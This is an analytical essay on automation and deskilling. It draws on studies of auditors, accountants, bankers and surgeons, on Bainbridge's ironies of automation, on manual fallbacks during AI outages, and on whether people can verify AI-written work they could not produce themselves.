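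These auditors had about six years' experience on average, and audit firms had by then used such software for more than a decade. Most had therefore probably worked with it since they joined, so they more likely never built up the knowledge than forgot it. But nobody tested them when they started, and the firms may also have differed in whom they hired and how they trained them. A firm might even choose restrictive software because it has little faith in its staff's judgement, in which case the weaker knowledge came before the software. Listing risks from memory is also only a small part of auditing, and someone whose screen displays the risks every day has little reason to memorise them.

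In a similar 2012 study, which Arnold and colleagues summarise, Stuart and Prawitt compared auditors from a firm that prescribed its methods closely with auditors from a firm that left more to individual judgement. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but the auditors from the more prescriptive firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had just hired weaker people, they should have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were so easy that everyone did well.

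In a 2008 study, McCall, Arnold and Sutton compared novices rather than firms. They gave some novices a knowledge management system, a store of expert knowledge that users can consult, while others learned the same task without it. The novices with the system did better than the others while they had it and significantly worse once the researchers took it away. This design is close to what a test of the generational prediction needs. However, the study covered a single learning task, and someone who relied on the system for an afternoon might catch up in a week. Two of the three researchers had also proposed the theory they were testing.

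Arnold and colleagues then tested whether better software could prevent the loss. They ran three-day training sessions in which 67 novice accounting professionals worked through six re-enacted client cases with a decision aid. Some participants saw screens that grouped information the way experts do, and others saw a generic layout. For some, explanations appeared automatically and became more advanced as the training went on, while others had to ask for them. The expert layout and the automatic explanations each brought novices' understanding of how the subject fits together closer to that of experts. The design of a decision aid can therefore affect how much newcomers learn from it, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned more by working the cases by hand, because everyone used some version of the software.

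### The firm that took its software away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by accident in November 2016, while interviewing staff at a Finnish accounting and technology firm with almost 1,000 employees about automation in general. Three experienced accountants told them they were struggling with a task that a program had done until the year before. The researchers returned to the firm several times up to 2020, and also spoke to the program's makers and an official of the national accounting association. They conducted 25 interviews with 16 people.

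The task was fixed asset management, which means tracking the value of things like buildings and machines as they age. Finnish companies may write off different amounts in their accounts and for tax. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's value in its accounts but only €6,000 for tax, its accountant must carry the €4,000 difference forward. If the accountant forgets, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

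From 2008, a specialised program did most of the accounting for fixed assets. The accountants entered what an asset had cost and how to write it off, and the program calculated the rest. It printed a report that looked just like the tax office's form and suggested answers to questions that officials might ask. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. The firm appointed one employee to attend outside training and pass on changes in the law. It only encouraged the others to take outside courses, and nobody tested what they knew.

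In 2015 the firm's managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single general system. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old program, and the accountants could not tell them exactly what it did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the staff went back to spreadsheets. The employee who had attended the outside training left soon afterwards.

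Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two kinds of write-off, because the old program had always done it. One accountant recalled that the planners of the new system had left out this step as a "luxury feature". The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

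The interviews let us compare three accountants, whom the researchers call Sue, Amy and Mary.

| | Before the program | While the firm used it | After the firm dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | Had done the task by hand for years | Trusted the reports and stopped checking them | Felt unsure how to do the task, which now took up most of her time |
| Amy | Had not done the task by hand | Often stopped listening in training sessions | Did not know that some of the steps existed |
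| Mary | Joined at about the time the program arrived | Pasted its suggested answers into replies to the tax office | Found that the process became clearer as she practised |

In their 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish the two main cases by noting that Sue had lost a manual skill, while Amy never had it. Yet Sue did not notice the missing step for about a year either, so in this case a former manual worker protected the firm no better than a newcomer. Her manual experience, from more than seven years earlier, was apparently too old to help, much as long-haul captains' years of hand-flying did not make up for their few recent landings.

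All three eventually learned what they needed. The accountants opened old client records in the discarded program and rebuilt its calculations in spreadsheets. They studied its manual and the tax rules, attended compulsory courses and wrote guides for their successors. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The researchers did not measure whether Sue recovered faster than Amy, a comparison that would show how relearning differs from learning for the first time.

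Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the program's reliability caused the trouble. Because it made no visible mistakes, the accountants saw no reason to check it, and their managers saw no reason to insist on training. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed assets very well, was surprised by how little her staff understood. When she asked one accountant where some figures came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

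The evidence is what people remembered and how they explained it. Only four of the interviewees had lived through the loss of skill, and the researchers never tested anyone. The accountants may also have blamed lost skill for problems partly caused by a badly planned change of software. If someone had listed every step the old program performed, the staff would have known that the differences needed recording, even if they did not know how.

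### Junior bankers who ran the tools

The accountants all worked under one set of habits, so their case cannot show whether different habits would have protected them. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) allows a comparison, because it draws on two years of observing how four groups in one investment bank used software to analyse financial data. Such an analysis might estimate what a company is worth, based on assumptions such as how fast sales will grow. In *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, Anthony (2018) points out that modern tools contain assumptions that workers would once have made themselves.

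Every group had a way of deciding whether to trust an analysis, but they divided this work differently. In some, junior bankers gathered the data and ran the tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In others, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors commented on their reasoning and choices.

Where senior bankers kept the interpretation to themselves, both they and the juniors took the software's calculations for granted without understanding them. Where juniors shared in the interpretation, the bankers knew which algorithms they were using and how these could affect the answer. Anthony found that treating the tools as black boxes affected the bankers' analyses and limited how much expertise the juniors developed, with consequences for their careers.

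All four groups used analytical software, so using it does not by itself stop a newcomer from learning. A senior who asks a junior to defend an assumption gives the junior practice and feedback, even if neither of them does the arithmetic. In some of these groups, ordinary conversation about the work supplied the practice that automation removes, which counts against the last premise of the generational prediction, that nothing else supplies it.

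The division of labour also means that juniors who only assemble data will one day have to interpret it as seniors, without having practised. In the groups that split the work this way, even the current seniors did not understand the tools, so they could hardly have taught juniors to use them.

The bankers were not assigned to groups at random, so the explanation could run the other way. Groups with abler juniors may have trusted them with more, or groups with unusual deals may have had to discuss every step. Anthony judged the bankers' understanding by watching them work and did not test them on an analysis without the software. Four groups in one bank are enough to show that people in the same profession can use their tools in very different ways, but not how common each way is.

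### Surgeons beside the robot

Junior bankers who assembled data at least had a part in the work, but trainee surgeons can lose even that when a hospital buys a surgical robot. In a traditional open operation, the surgeon works through a large cut with trainees at the table, and the trainees do more of each operation as they improve. In a robotic operation, the senior surgeon controls the whole procedure from a console, steering instruments inside the patient, and needs less help from trainees.

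*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared how trainees learn open and robotic surgery. Matt Beane spent two years observing both kinds of operation at five sites, then interviewed surgeons about their training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The approved way of learning, in which trainees gradually take part in more of the work, still worked well for open surgery but failed for robotic surgery because trainees had so little to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery. Surgeons in the United States performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, so the shortage of practice affected a fast-growing part of their profession.

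A minority of trainees still became competent, by methods that broke the profession's norms. They specialised in the robot early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed away from the operating table, although surgeons valued realistic practice much more. They also operated close to the limit of their ability with little supervision, even though hospital rules called for an expert to watch them. Beane calls these methods "shadow learning", and hospitals neither forbade nor punished them.

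Unlike the newcomers in the generational prediction, Beane's trainees lacked a skill they would need every day in their job, which was operating with the robot. Senior surgeons had learned the new technique, but the trainees were shut out of it. Beane warns that the profession was producing too few experts to meet demand, and that the successful trainees had become too specialised. He later argued similarly about AI in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, saying that tools which speed up senior engineers can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts.

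It is hard to tell how much the unofficial methods helped. Trainees who found extra hours and talked their way into difficult operations were probably more determined than their colleagues, and might have done better under any system. Some may also have had more helpful supervisors. Beane's observations explain well why most trainees got little practice, but a trial that gave a random half of them more console time would better test whether practice was all they lacked.

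Beane's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, also describes surgical teams that normally used new, well-maintained robots but occasionally had to use an old, unreliable one. Their patients did just as well with it. The staff made up for its faults through extra work that their colleagues often did not see or value. But these teams still had a working robot, so they never had to return to open surgery.

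### When keyhole surgery becomes open surgery

Surgeons sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery in the middle of an operation, which they call conversion. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon passes a camera and long, thin instruments through small cuts. If heavy bleeding or scar tissue makes it unsafe to continue, the surgeon makes a large cut and finishes by the open method.

Converting a keyhole operation to open surgery is much like taking over from an automated system. It tends to happen in the hardest cases, often with little warning, and requires a technique the surgeon may seldom use. Once keyhole surgery became the normal way to do many routine operations, such as removing a gallbladder, the straightforward open operations on which earlier surgeons had learned became scarce. A surgeon trained since then may do an open gallbladder operation mainly when a keyhole one has gone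 wrong. As in the automated plants Bainbridge described, the new method left the difficult cases to people with less practice.

Surgeons are nevertheless better placed than a supervisor who has been watching a screen. They have been operating all along, so they know the patient's anatomy and why the keyhole method failed, and they do not have to build up working storage from nothing. Keyhole surgery also teaches them how tissue behaves and where the dangers are. They may lack practice in working through a large cut, with different instruments and a different view. In a large hospital they can often call a colleague who learned the open method first, although such colleagues are retiring.

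Complication rates alone cannot show how serious the gap is, because patients whose operations are converted are often sicker or already bleeding and would tend to do worse under any surgeon. A fair comparison would match conversions by difficulty, then compare surgeons who did many open operations in training with surgeons who did few. It would also have to separate the effect of open training from that of age, as with pilots. Beane's successful robotic trainees would be especially useful to include because they gave up general training to specialise.

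### Why the gap can stay hidden

The auditors, accountants and novices all produced acceptable work until someone took the software away. Someone who practises with a tool can hand in the same work as someone who lets the tool do it for them. A reader of the Finnish firm's tax reports, for example, could not have told whether the accountant understood them. Yao (2026) makes the same point about programmers who use AI in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, and treats Beane's surgical robot as a precedent.

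The gap was noticeable in some professions. Most of Beane's trainees were visibly unable to operate with the robot, and Anthony found that the bankers' habits affected the analyses they produced. A gap is easiest to miss when the software does the whole task, rarely fails and produces a result in the form a professional would have used. The Finnish program met all three conditions, but a surgical robot meets none of them because the surgeon still has to do the operation.

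Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be invisible while the software is running, even to the people concerned. They use this to explain why some earlier studies found that business software deskilled employees, while others, including Sayed's study of the systems that companies use to run their operations, found that it did not. They may be right, but the claim is hard to disprove, because one can always say that a study that found no loss was done too early. Only a test without the software can settle the question. Dowling, Stuart and Prawitt, and McCall and colleagues ran such tests, which is why the audit studies are the strongest evidence here despite their small scale. In the Polish colonoscopy clinics, too, researchers could measure a decline only because doctors still did some examinations without AI.

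The choice of cases may also exaggerate the problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm because something had gone wrong there, and they probably would not have noticed a firm that dropped a similar program without trouble. They add that companies are reluctant to admit researchers who want to study lost skills, so failures may be under-reported. Too few sites have been studied to tell which bias is larger.

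## Does knowledge work have a manual fallback?

When the Finnish firm dropped its accounting program, its staff took about two years to regain the skills they needed, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes. Both groups had to do work that a machine had been doing for them, but the accountants could look things up, hire consultants and correct the tax reports afterwards.

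The generational prediction assumes that someone must still step in when an automated system fails, or judge whether its output is right. Pilots plainly have to step in. It is less clear that lawyers, programmers and doctors do when they use generative AI, or AI agents that carry out many steps by themselves. That depends on whether their work has a manual fallback, a way for people to get it done when the system fails or nobody can trust it.

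### What makes a takeover hard

An operator who takes over a plant or an aircraft usually gets no warning and has limited time before the process reaches a dangerous state. A takeover is possible because there is a known safe state to aim for, such as a cold reactor or an aircraft on the ground, and the controls still work, so a person with enough skill can get there.

Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they leave to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Other processes, such as an aircraft in flight, must be stabilised instead. If a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down by hand. For faster failures, an operator may be able to gain time with responses that have become automatic through frequent practice on a realistic simulator. When a failure develops within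 seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only a machine can respond in time. Knowing the current state of the process would not help the operator, because such failures give no warning. If engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

Bainbridge closed the paper by remarking that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers" but are less effective under it. Much of her argument about manual takeover therefore depends on time pressure. Given enough time, an operator who has forgotten how a process behaves can read about it, and one who doesn't know its current state can work it out.

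### A brief, a software system and a diagnosis

| | Plant or aircraft | Legal brief | Software in service | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep moving? | Yes | No | Yes | Slowly in most illnesses, fast in a few |
| Time to act | Seconds to minutes | Days or weeks, until a deadline | Minutes to hours | Minutes to weeks |
| Sudden handover? | Often | Rarely | Often | Sometimes, in mid-examination |
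| Safe state | Shut down, or land | Leave it unfiled | Previous version, or switched off | Stable patient, or another doctor |
| Do the controls work? | Usually | Yes | Yes, for someone who understands the system | Usually |

Writing a legal brief is very unlike running an industrial plant, because a draft does not change while nobody is working on it. If a lawyer finds that an AI tool has cited a case that does not exist, or the tool stops working halfway through a draft, the lawyer can start again, give the draft to a colleague or leave it until the next day. The delay does no harm until the deadline is near, so a junior who has never written a brief alone can spend three days on one that a senior would finish in an afternoon.

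Most diagnoses can wait too. If software that marks decay on dental X-rays fails, the dentist can read the image the next day or send it to someone else. A doctor whose colonoscopy software fails during an examination must finish without it, but the camera still works and the patient is in no immediate danger. The likely harm is a missed growth, which may go unnoticed for years. The size of that harm is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate as contested, partly because the researchers who measured it did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. A suspected stroke is more urgent because the patient may lose brain tissue while the hospital looks for someone to read the scan.

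Writers who apply Bainbridge to AI agents do not always make these distinctions. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, goes through her paper passage by passage and finds that most of it fits office work. He expects that language models will always make some errors, so people will have to check them. He also makes the generational prediction about these checkers. He concludes that to monitor an AI system properly and intervene, a person would have to do the same work all day, which is impossible because the AI now does it.

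Friedrichsen's conclusion is too strong for a brief. Bainbridge's paradox was about on-line control, where the operator must know what the process is doing at that moment. Someone reviewing a finished draft does not need to have followed its production minute by minute, if they have time to read it. Friedrichsen's worry about successors' long-term knowledge still applies, because a reviewer has to know what a good brief looks like. He accepts that some work, such as market research, can tolerate errors and go unsupervised. He says software cannot, because customers expect it to run reliably, though he grants in a footnote that human developers also ship errors.

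When a draft can wait, nobody has to take over in Bainbridge's sense. Someone still has to judge the output, though, which raises the separate question of whether people can check work they could not have done themselves.

### Where the clock comes back

Software that customers are already using behaves much more like an industrial plant. If an update makes an online shop charge people twice, the wrong charges add up every minute, and the engineers on duty have to act before they fully understand the fault. They can often reach a safe state by restoring the previous version or switching the shop off, which matches Bainbridge's advice for processes that can be stopped with little disruption. But restoring the old version does not refund the customers, and it may be impossible if many later changes depend on the faulty one. And a hospital cannot switch off its patient records without disrupting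 care.

In such an emergency, engineers who wrote the code themselves have some memory of how it works and why they built it that way. If an AI agent wrote it and nobody read it, no one has that memory, however good they are at programming. Bainbridge's operators lost their working storage when they stopped controlling the process. Nobody ever had any for the unread code, so the engineer has to build it from nothing while the wrong charges pile up. Another AI might explain the code faster than its human author could have remembered it, but relying on that AI would not be a manual fallback.

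It is hard to know how much code goes unread. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined changes that developers using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proposed on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged (added to the project) by the person who proposed them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median change was merged less than half an hour after it was proposed. The developers may have read every line beforehand, and many of the projects are their own, so the figures would differ at a company that requires a second reader. Still, for most of these changes, a colleague who had to repair the code would probably be seeing it for the first time.

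Lawyers also face deadlines. A court will often allow more time for a brief but will seldom accept a claim filed after the legal time limit. A hearing is stricter still, because a judge may ask about a case in the brief and expect an answer within seconds. A lawyer who researched the brief by hand has also read the cases that were left out of it, while one who spent an hour checking an AI's draft may know little beyond what is on the page and so go into the hearing short of working storage.

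### Having the skill but not the hours

An office whose staff have kept all their skills can still lack a usable fallback, because AI may have raised its output far beyond what they could produce by hand. In an invented example, ten lawyers have 80 working hours a day between them. Checking an AI's draft takes them an hour, so they can finish 80 drafts a day. Writing a draft by hand takes a trained lawyer five hours and someone who never learned to do it ten, so without the AI they could finish 16 a day if all were trained and 8 if none were.

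| Who writes the drafts | Hours per draft | Drafts per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI, checked by the lawyers | 1 | 80 |
| Ten lawyers who learned by hand | 5 | 16 |
| Five who learned and five who never did | 5 or 10 | 12 |
| A weaker AI, checked more carefully | 1.5 | 53 |

When the AI fails, the firm loses 64 of its 80 drafts a day even if all ten lawyers are fully skilled at drafting by hand. It loses 68 if the five newcomers never learned, so training them would restore only four drafts a day. The firm would need 50 trained lawyers to produce all 80 by hand.

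Those four drafts can still matter. If 14 drafts are due in court that day, only the fully trained office can meet every deadline. Over a long outage, the difference is modest. Suppose the firm normally needs 60 drafts a day, 20 fewer than it can produce with AI. After 15 working days without AI, the trained office has a backlog of 660 drafts and needs 33 working days to clear it. The mixed office has a backlog of 720 and needs 36.

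The result depends on how much time the AI saves. If a trained lawyer needed only two hours to write a draft and an untrained one four, the offices would produce 40 and 30 drafts by hand. Lack of training would then account for a fifth of the mixed office's shortfall, compared with about a seventeenth in the first example. The more the AI speeds up the work, the smaller the share of the shortfall that comes from lack of training. Both examples assume that the untrained lawyers eventually write an acceptable draft. If they cannot, the mixed office in the first example produces only eight.

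Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same limit to people who review AI output with a formula in which the number of items multiplied by the hours each one needs cannot exceed the hours reviewers have. When there is more work than that, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Naito cites research finding that when a promotion reduces patent examiners' hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An office that loses its AI may likewise produce as many drafts as before by lowering its standards, and counting drafts would not reveal the failure.

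In some fields, the incoming work would not shrink during an outage. Anyone can file a patent application or a lawsuit, so a patent office could lose its AI while applicants kept theirs. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the review staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito assumed the growth rate and has not fitted the model to any real institution. A hospital is better placed because its caseload depends on how many patients it has, so a fixed staff may be able to keep up, as long as the hospital does not cut staff because AI has made the work faster.

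### What happened when the AI stopped

An outage is easier to deal with than most failures because everyone notices it. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and a chatbot that does not load fails much more obviously than one that invents a legal case.

Outages are also frequent and mostly short. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* uses the companies' own figures to put downtime over 90 days in 2026 at about 8 hours for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a count by the internet-testing company Ookla of days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with one of four AI services. The count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. Part of that rise may come from growth in users, because Ookla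 compared each day with the service's median over the whole period, and a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily towards the end.

The best evidence on how people work during outages comes from a call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large software firm, where an AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Staff could edit or ignore the suggestions, and they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with the assistant. The system sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, leaving almost every chat without suggestions.

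Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI assistant went down, staff's chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before it was introduced. They reasoned that staff who had merely come to rely on it would do worse during outages. Staff were hardly faster in outages a month after they got the assistant, but clearly faster after three months. Those who had rarely followed its suggestions showed no gain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and different kinds of customer may have written in during them. The researchers could measure how long these chats lasted, but not whether they solved the problem.

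This is a counterexample to the claim that working with AI leaves people helpless without it. A plausible explanation is that the staff still conducted every conversation and saw how customers reacted to the suggested replies they sent, so they kept practising and getting feedback. They would get neither practice nor feedback if an agent handled the whole chat.

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who used data on 36,000 GitHub users. They found that experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from small delays on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few people had probably come to depend on it, and the models of that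 time wrote much worse code than today's.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable for 19 days. Hua compared 297 developers who had been using it with 8,908 who had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout. The Fable users moved to other models within a day, mostly to Opus 4.8. They proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the suspension. The share of their changes merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

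The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it, which may be why they seemed to recover easily. More than nine in ten of their changes were being merged, usually on the decision of whoever wrote the change, so the merge rate could hardly reveal a fall in quality. Most importantly, they still had an AI, so the episode is good evidence about replacing one model with another but no evidence about writing code by hand.

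In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy AI users in South Korea to go four working days without AI and keep a diary. Five were students in engineering or computer science, one was a junior developer, and others had jobs such as teaching English. The participants managed, but they put tasks off, dropped some and lowered their standards for others. One stopped polishing emails to a professor, and an English teacher rearranged her schedule and worked overtime. They had grown reluctant to ask other people for help, though two of those who did found it more useful than the AI.

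One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She told the researchers that she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week. She is the clearest case here of a person with no manual fallback, and her reluctance shows why a voluntary study will tend to miss such people. The study had only ten participants and did not measure the quality of their work, so the diaries can show which problems arise but not how common or serious they are.

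### Other ways to keep working

In the invented law firm, a weaker AI restored output to 53 drafts a day, more than three times what a fully trained staff could write by hand. A second AI is therefore the obvious fallback for most offices, but they would still need human judgement. Naito objects to using AI to check AI because someone must then verify the checker, and the lawyers in the example still read every draft.

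Switching to a second AI does little good if it fails at the same time as the first, as Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all went down. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that three at once are unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude and Grok began to fail at about 13:30 UTC and ChatGPT shortly before 15:00, and nobody has shown a shared cause. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and xAI a failure at its Memphis computer centre. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm any.

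The companies' own figures suggest that if ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, both would be down at once for about three minutes in 90 days. On the morning of 3 September, both were down at once for at least half an hour. One such overlap does not prove that their failures are linked, but a firm would be unwise to assume that they are not. It could also run a model on its own computers, which would keep working during a provider's outage.

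An older tool can serve as a fallback if somebody has kept it, as the Finnish accountants found with their discarded program. The Korean participants went back to ordinary search engines and found that choosing keywords, once routine, had become laborious. Hua's developers found it easy to return to an older AI model because it worked in the same way.

Stopping work often does the least harm, as with the automatic plants that Bainbridge would have shut down. A market-research team with a brief due next month can do something else during a three-hour outage, and most outages so far have been that short. Stopping is a poor plan when the work is already in service, a deadline is close, or the loss lasts for weeks, as with Fable 5.

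Friedrichsen suggests another fallback, in which specialists he calls "AI fixers" keep doing by hand the work that AI usually does and step in when it goes wrong. Fixers would stay in practice, unlike supervisors who only monitor, but they work best when faults arrive one at a time. Suppose 100 firms like the ten-lawyer office share 20 fixers, who together can write 32 drafts a day. If one firm loses its AI, the fixers can raise its manual output that day from 16 drafts to 48. If all 100 firms lose it on the same day, the fixers can add only about a third of a draft per firm.

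## Can a person check work they could not have done?

Someone has to judge an AI's legal draft before it goes to court, even though a lawyer with days to spare does not have to take over from a failed AI the way a pilot does. The generational prediction assumes that judging a draft takes the skill of writing one. If it doesn't, a profession could lose the skill of drafting and still supervise its AI well.

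Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), one of two papers that extended Bainbridge's argument to this kind of work, adds five ironies to the original ones. One is that the more naturally an AI writes, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it. People usually judge a report by who wrote it, how recent its data are and whether its parts conflict, but a chatbot removes those clues by merging many sources into one confident answer. Endsley also argues that people who cannot do a complex mental task themselves are badly placed to notice when an AI does it poorly, but she cites no experiment for this. Her first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, describes the chatbots of early 2023 and is out of date. Her point about checking still matters as long as better systems make mistakes.

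*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift in the job from producing work to evaluating it. Some programmers who used Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, said the work felt like proofreading. In one experiment, programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. The researchers suggested that checking the generated code had become the bottleneck. When the code went wrong, people could not use their intuition to find the fault, because they had not written the code.

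The tools in those studies made more mistakes than today's, so the time lost with them is weak evidence about current tools. Finding a fault in someone else's code is still hard, even for people who could have written it, because they lack the working storage that the writer built up while writing it. Someone who could never have written the code also lacks the skill.

### When checking is easier than doing

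Most people need a lot of trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 work. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, calls this a bounded check, one that confirms an answer with little effort and without redoing the work.

People can check much AI output without being able to produce it themselves. A programmer can run a set of tests on new software. A mathematician can give a proof to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step by fixed rules of logic. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case cited in a brief exists.

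Somebody still has to choose the right check and know what it leaves out. A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes the theorem someone typed in, but a person has to judge whether that is the theorem they wanted. An answer of 0.7 passes the test that a probability must lie between 0 and 1, but it may still be wrong. Tests of a payment program cover only the kinds of payment somebody thought to include.

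### When it takes the same knowledge

Other questions have no easy check. Osano's examples are whether a mathematical model suits the situation and whether a step in a proof is valid or only plausible. Osano argues that answering them takes about as much skill as doing the work, and often more, since avoiding a convincing mistake is easier than spotting one.

Suppose an AI has to forecast a lake's fish population, which starts at 1,000 and is growing at 20% a year. It could use an exponential model, in which the population keeps growing at that rate, or a logistic one, in which growth slows as the lake fills up. If the lake can hold 10,000 fish, the models predict almost the same number after one year, 1,200 and about 1,180. After twenty years they predict about 38,300 and 8,100. A student can substitute either solution into its equation and find that it balances. But to see that the exponential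 forecast is absurd, the student has to know something about lakes or about how such models behave.

Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which mathematics undergraduates also often judged poorly whether an argument proved a theorem. They relied on surface features such as layout and symbols, which usually look right in an AI's argument whether or not the argument is correct.

In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, the lawyer Cline describes an experienced attorney reviewing an AI's memorandum. She can see that it has left out a controlling authority, a decision that the court must follow, because she once made that mistake herself and a senior colleague corrected it. A junior who has only reviewed drafts has no such experience. Cline offers no measurements, but omissions do differ from invented cases, since a reviewer can look up a case named on the page but has nothing to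 look up when one is missing. Simkute and colleagues mention a study of law exams in which answers written with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues.

A second AI could search for the missing case, which would make this check easier. The reviewer would still need legal knowledge to decide whether each case it found controls the outcome, but that is a smaller task than finding them all.

### Who succeeds with a coding agent

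People can now direct work that they could not do by hand, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest body of evidence on how well they do this. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code by itself. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

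Claude read each session's transcript, rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale and judged whether the user got what they wanted. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's explicit approval. Novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, and people rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. Under a looser standard that included partial success, the figures were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for those rated intermediate or above. These comparisons adjust for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

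Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. Engineers may bring harder problems, which would hide some of their advantage. Still, a background in coding seems to add little when an agent writes the code.

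Anthropic concludes that knowledge of the problem matters more than the ability to program. In its example, an accountant who has never used Python tells Claude which rules a script must enforce, and notices when the script mishandles an unusual month-end case. The accountant counts as an expert because Anthropic rates expertise at the task, not by job title. This is good evidence against the idea that a supervisor needs every skill the machine has replaced. It does not show that accountants could supervise a script without having learned accounting, and most of them presumably learned it by doing accounts.

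The expertise rating also overlaps with the measure of success. Claude rated users by how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify and who tended to correct whom. Asking for tests makes a user look more expert and also makes the session more likely to end with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. A session that goes wrong for other reasons may make its user look like a novice. Some of the gap between 15% and 28% could come from how Anthropic measured it.

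Success here also does not mean the work was correct. Suppose a lawyer asks Claude for a script that flags contracts with a missing clause, tries it on three contracts and says it works. Anthropic would probably record a verified success, even if the script silently skips every scanned contract. The lawyer could find the fault without reading any code, but only by thinking to test a scanned contract.

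### Faults that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested directly whether people find such hidden faults. Their 36 participants, who were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The researchers had arranged for two functions to be correct, two to fail the checks supplied with the task, and two to contain a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

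In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault. A participant could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Self-rated skill made a difference: the six beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, and the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident.

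The trend supports the premise that judging work takes some of the skill needed to do it. But the groups were small, participants rated their own skill, and the defects varied so much in difficulty that people fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another. Everyone in the sample had also programmed before, so the study did not test people with no experience. Knowing how to code was clearly not enough, since the advanced programmers still missed six of their 14 defects.

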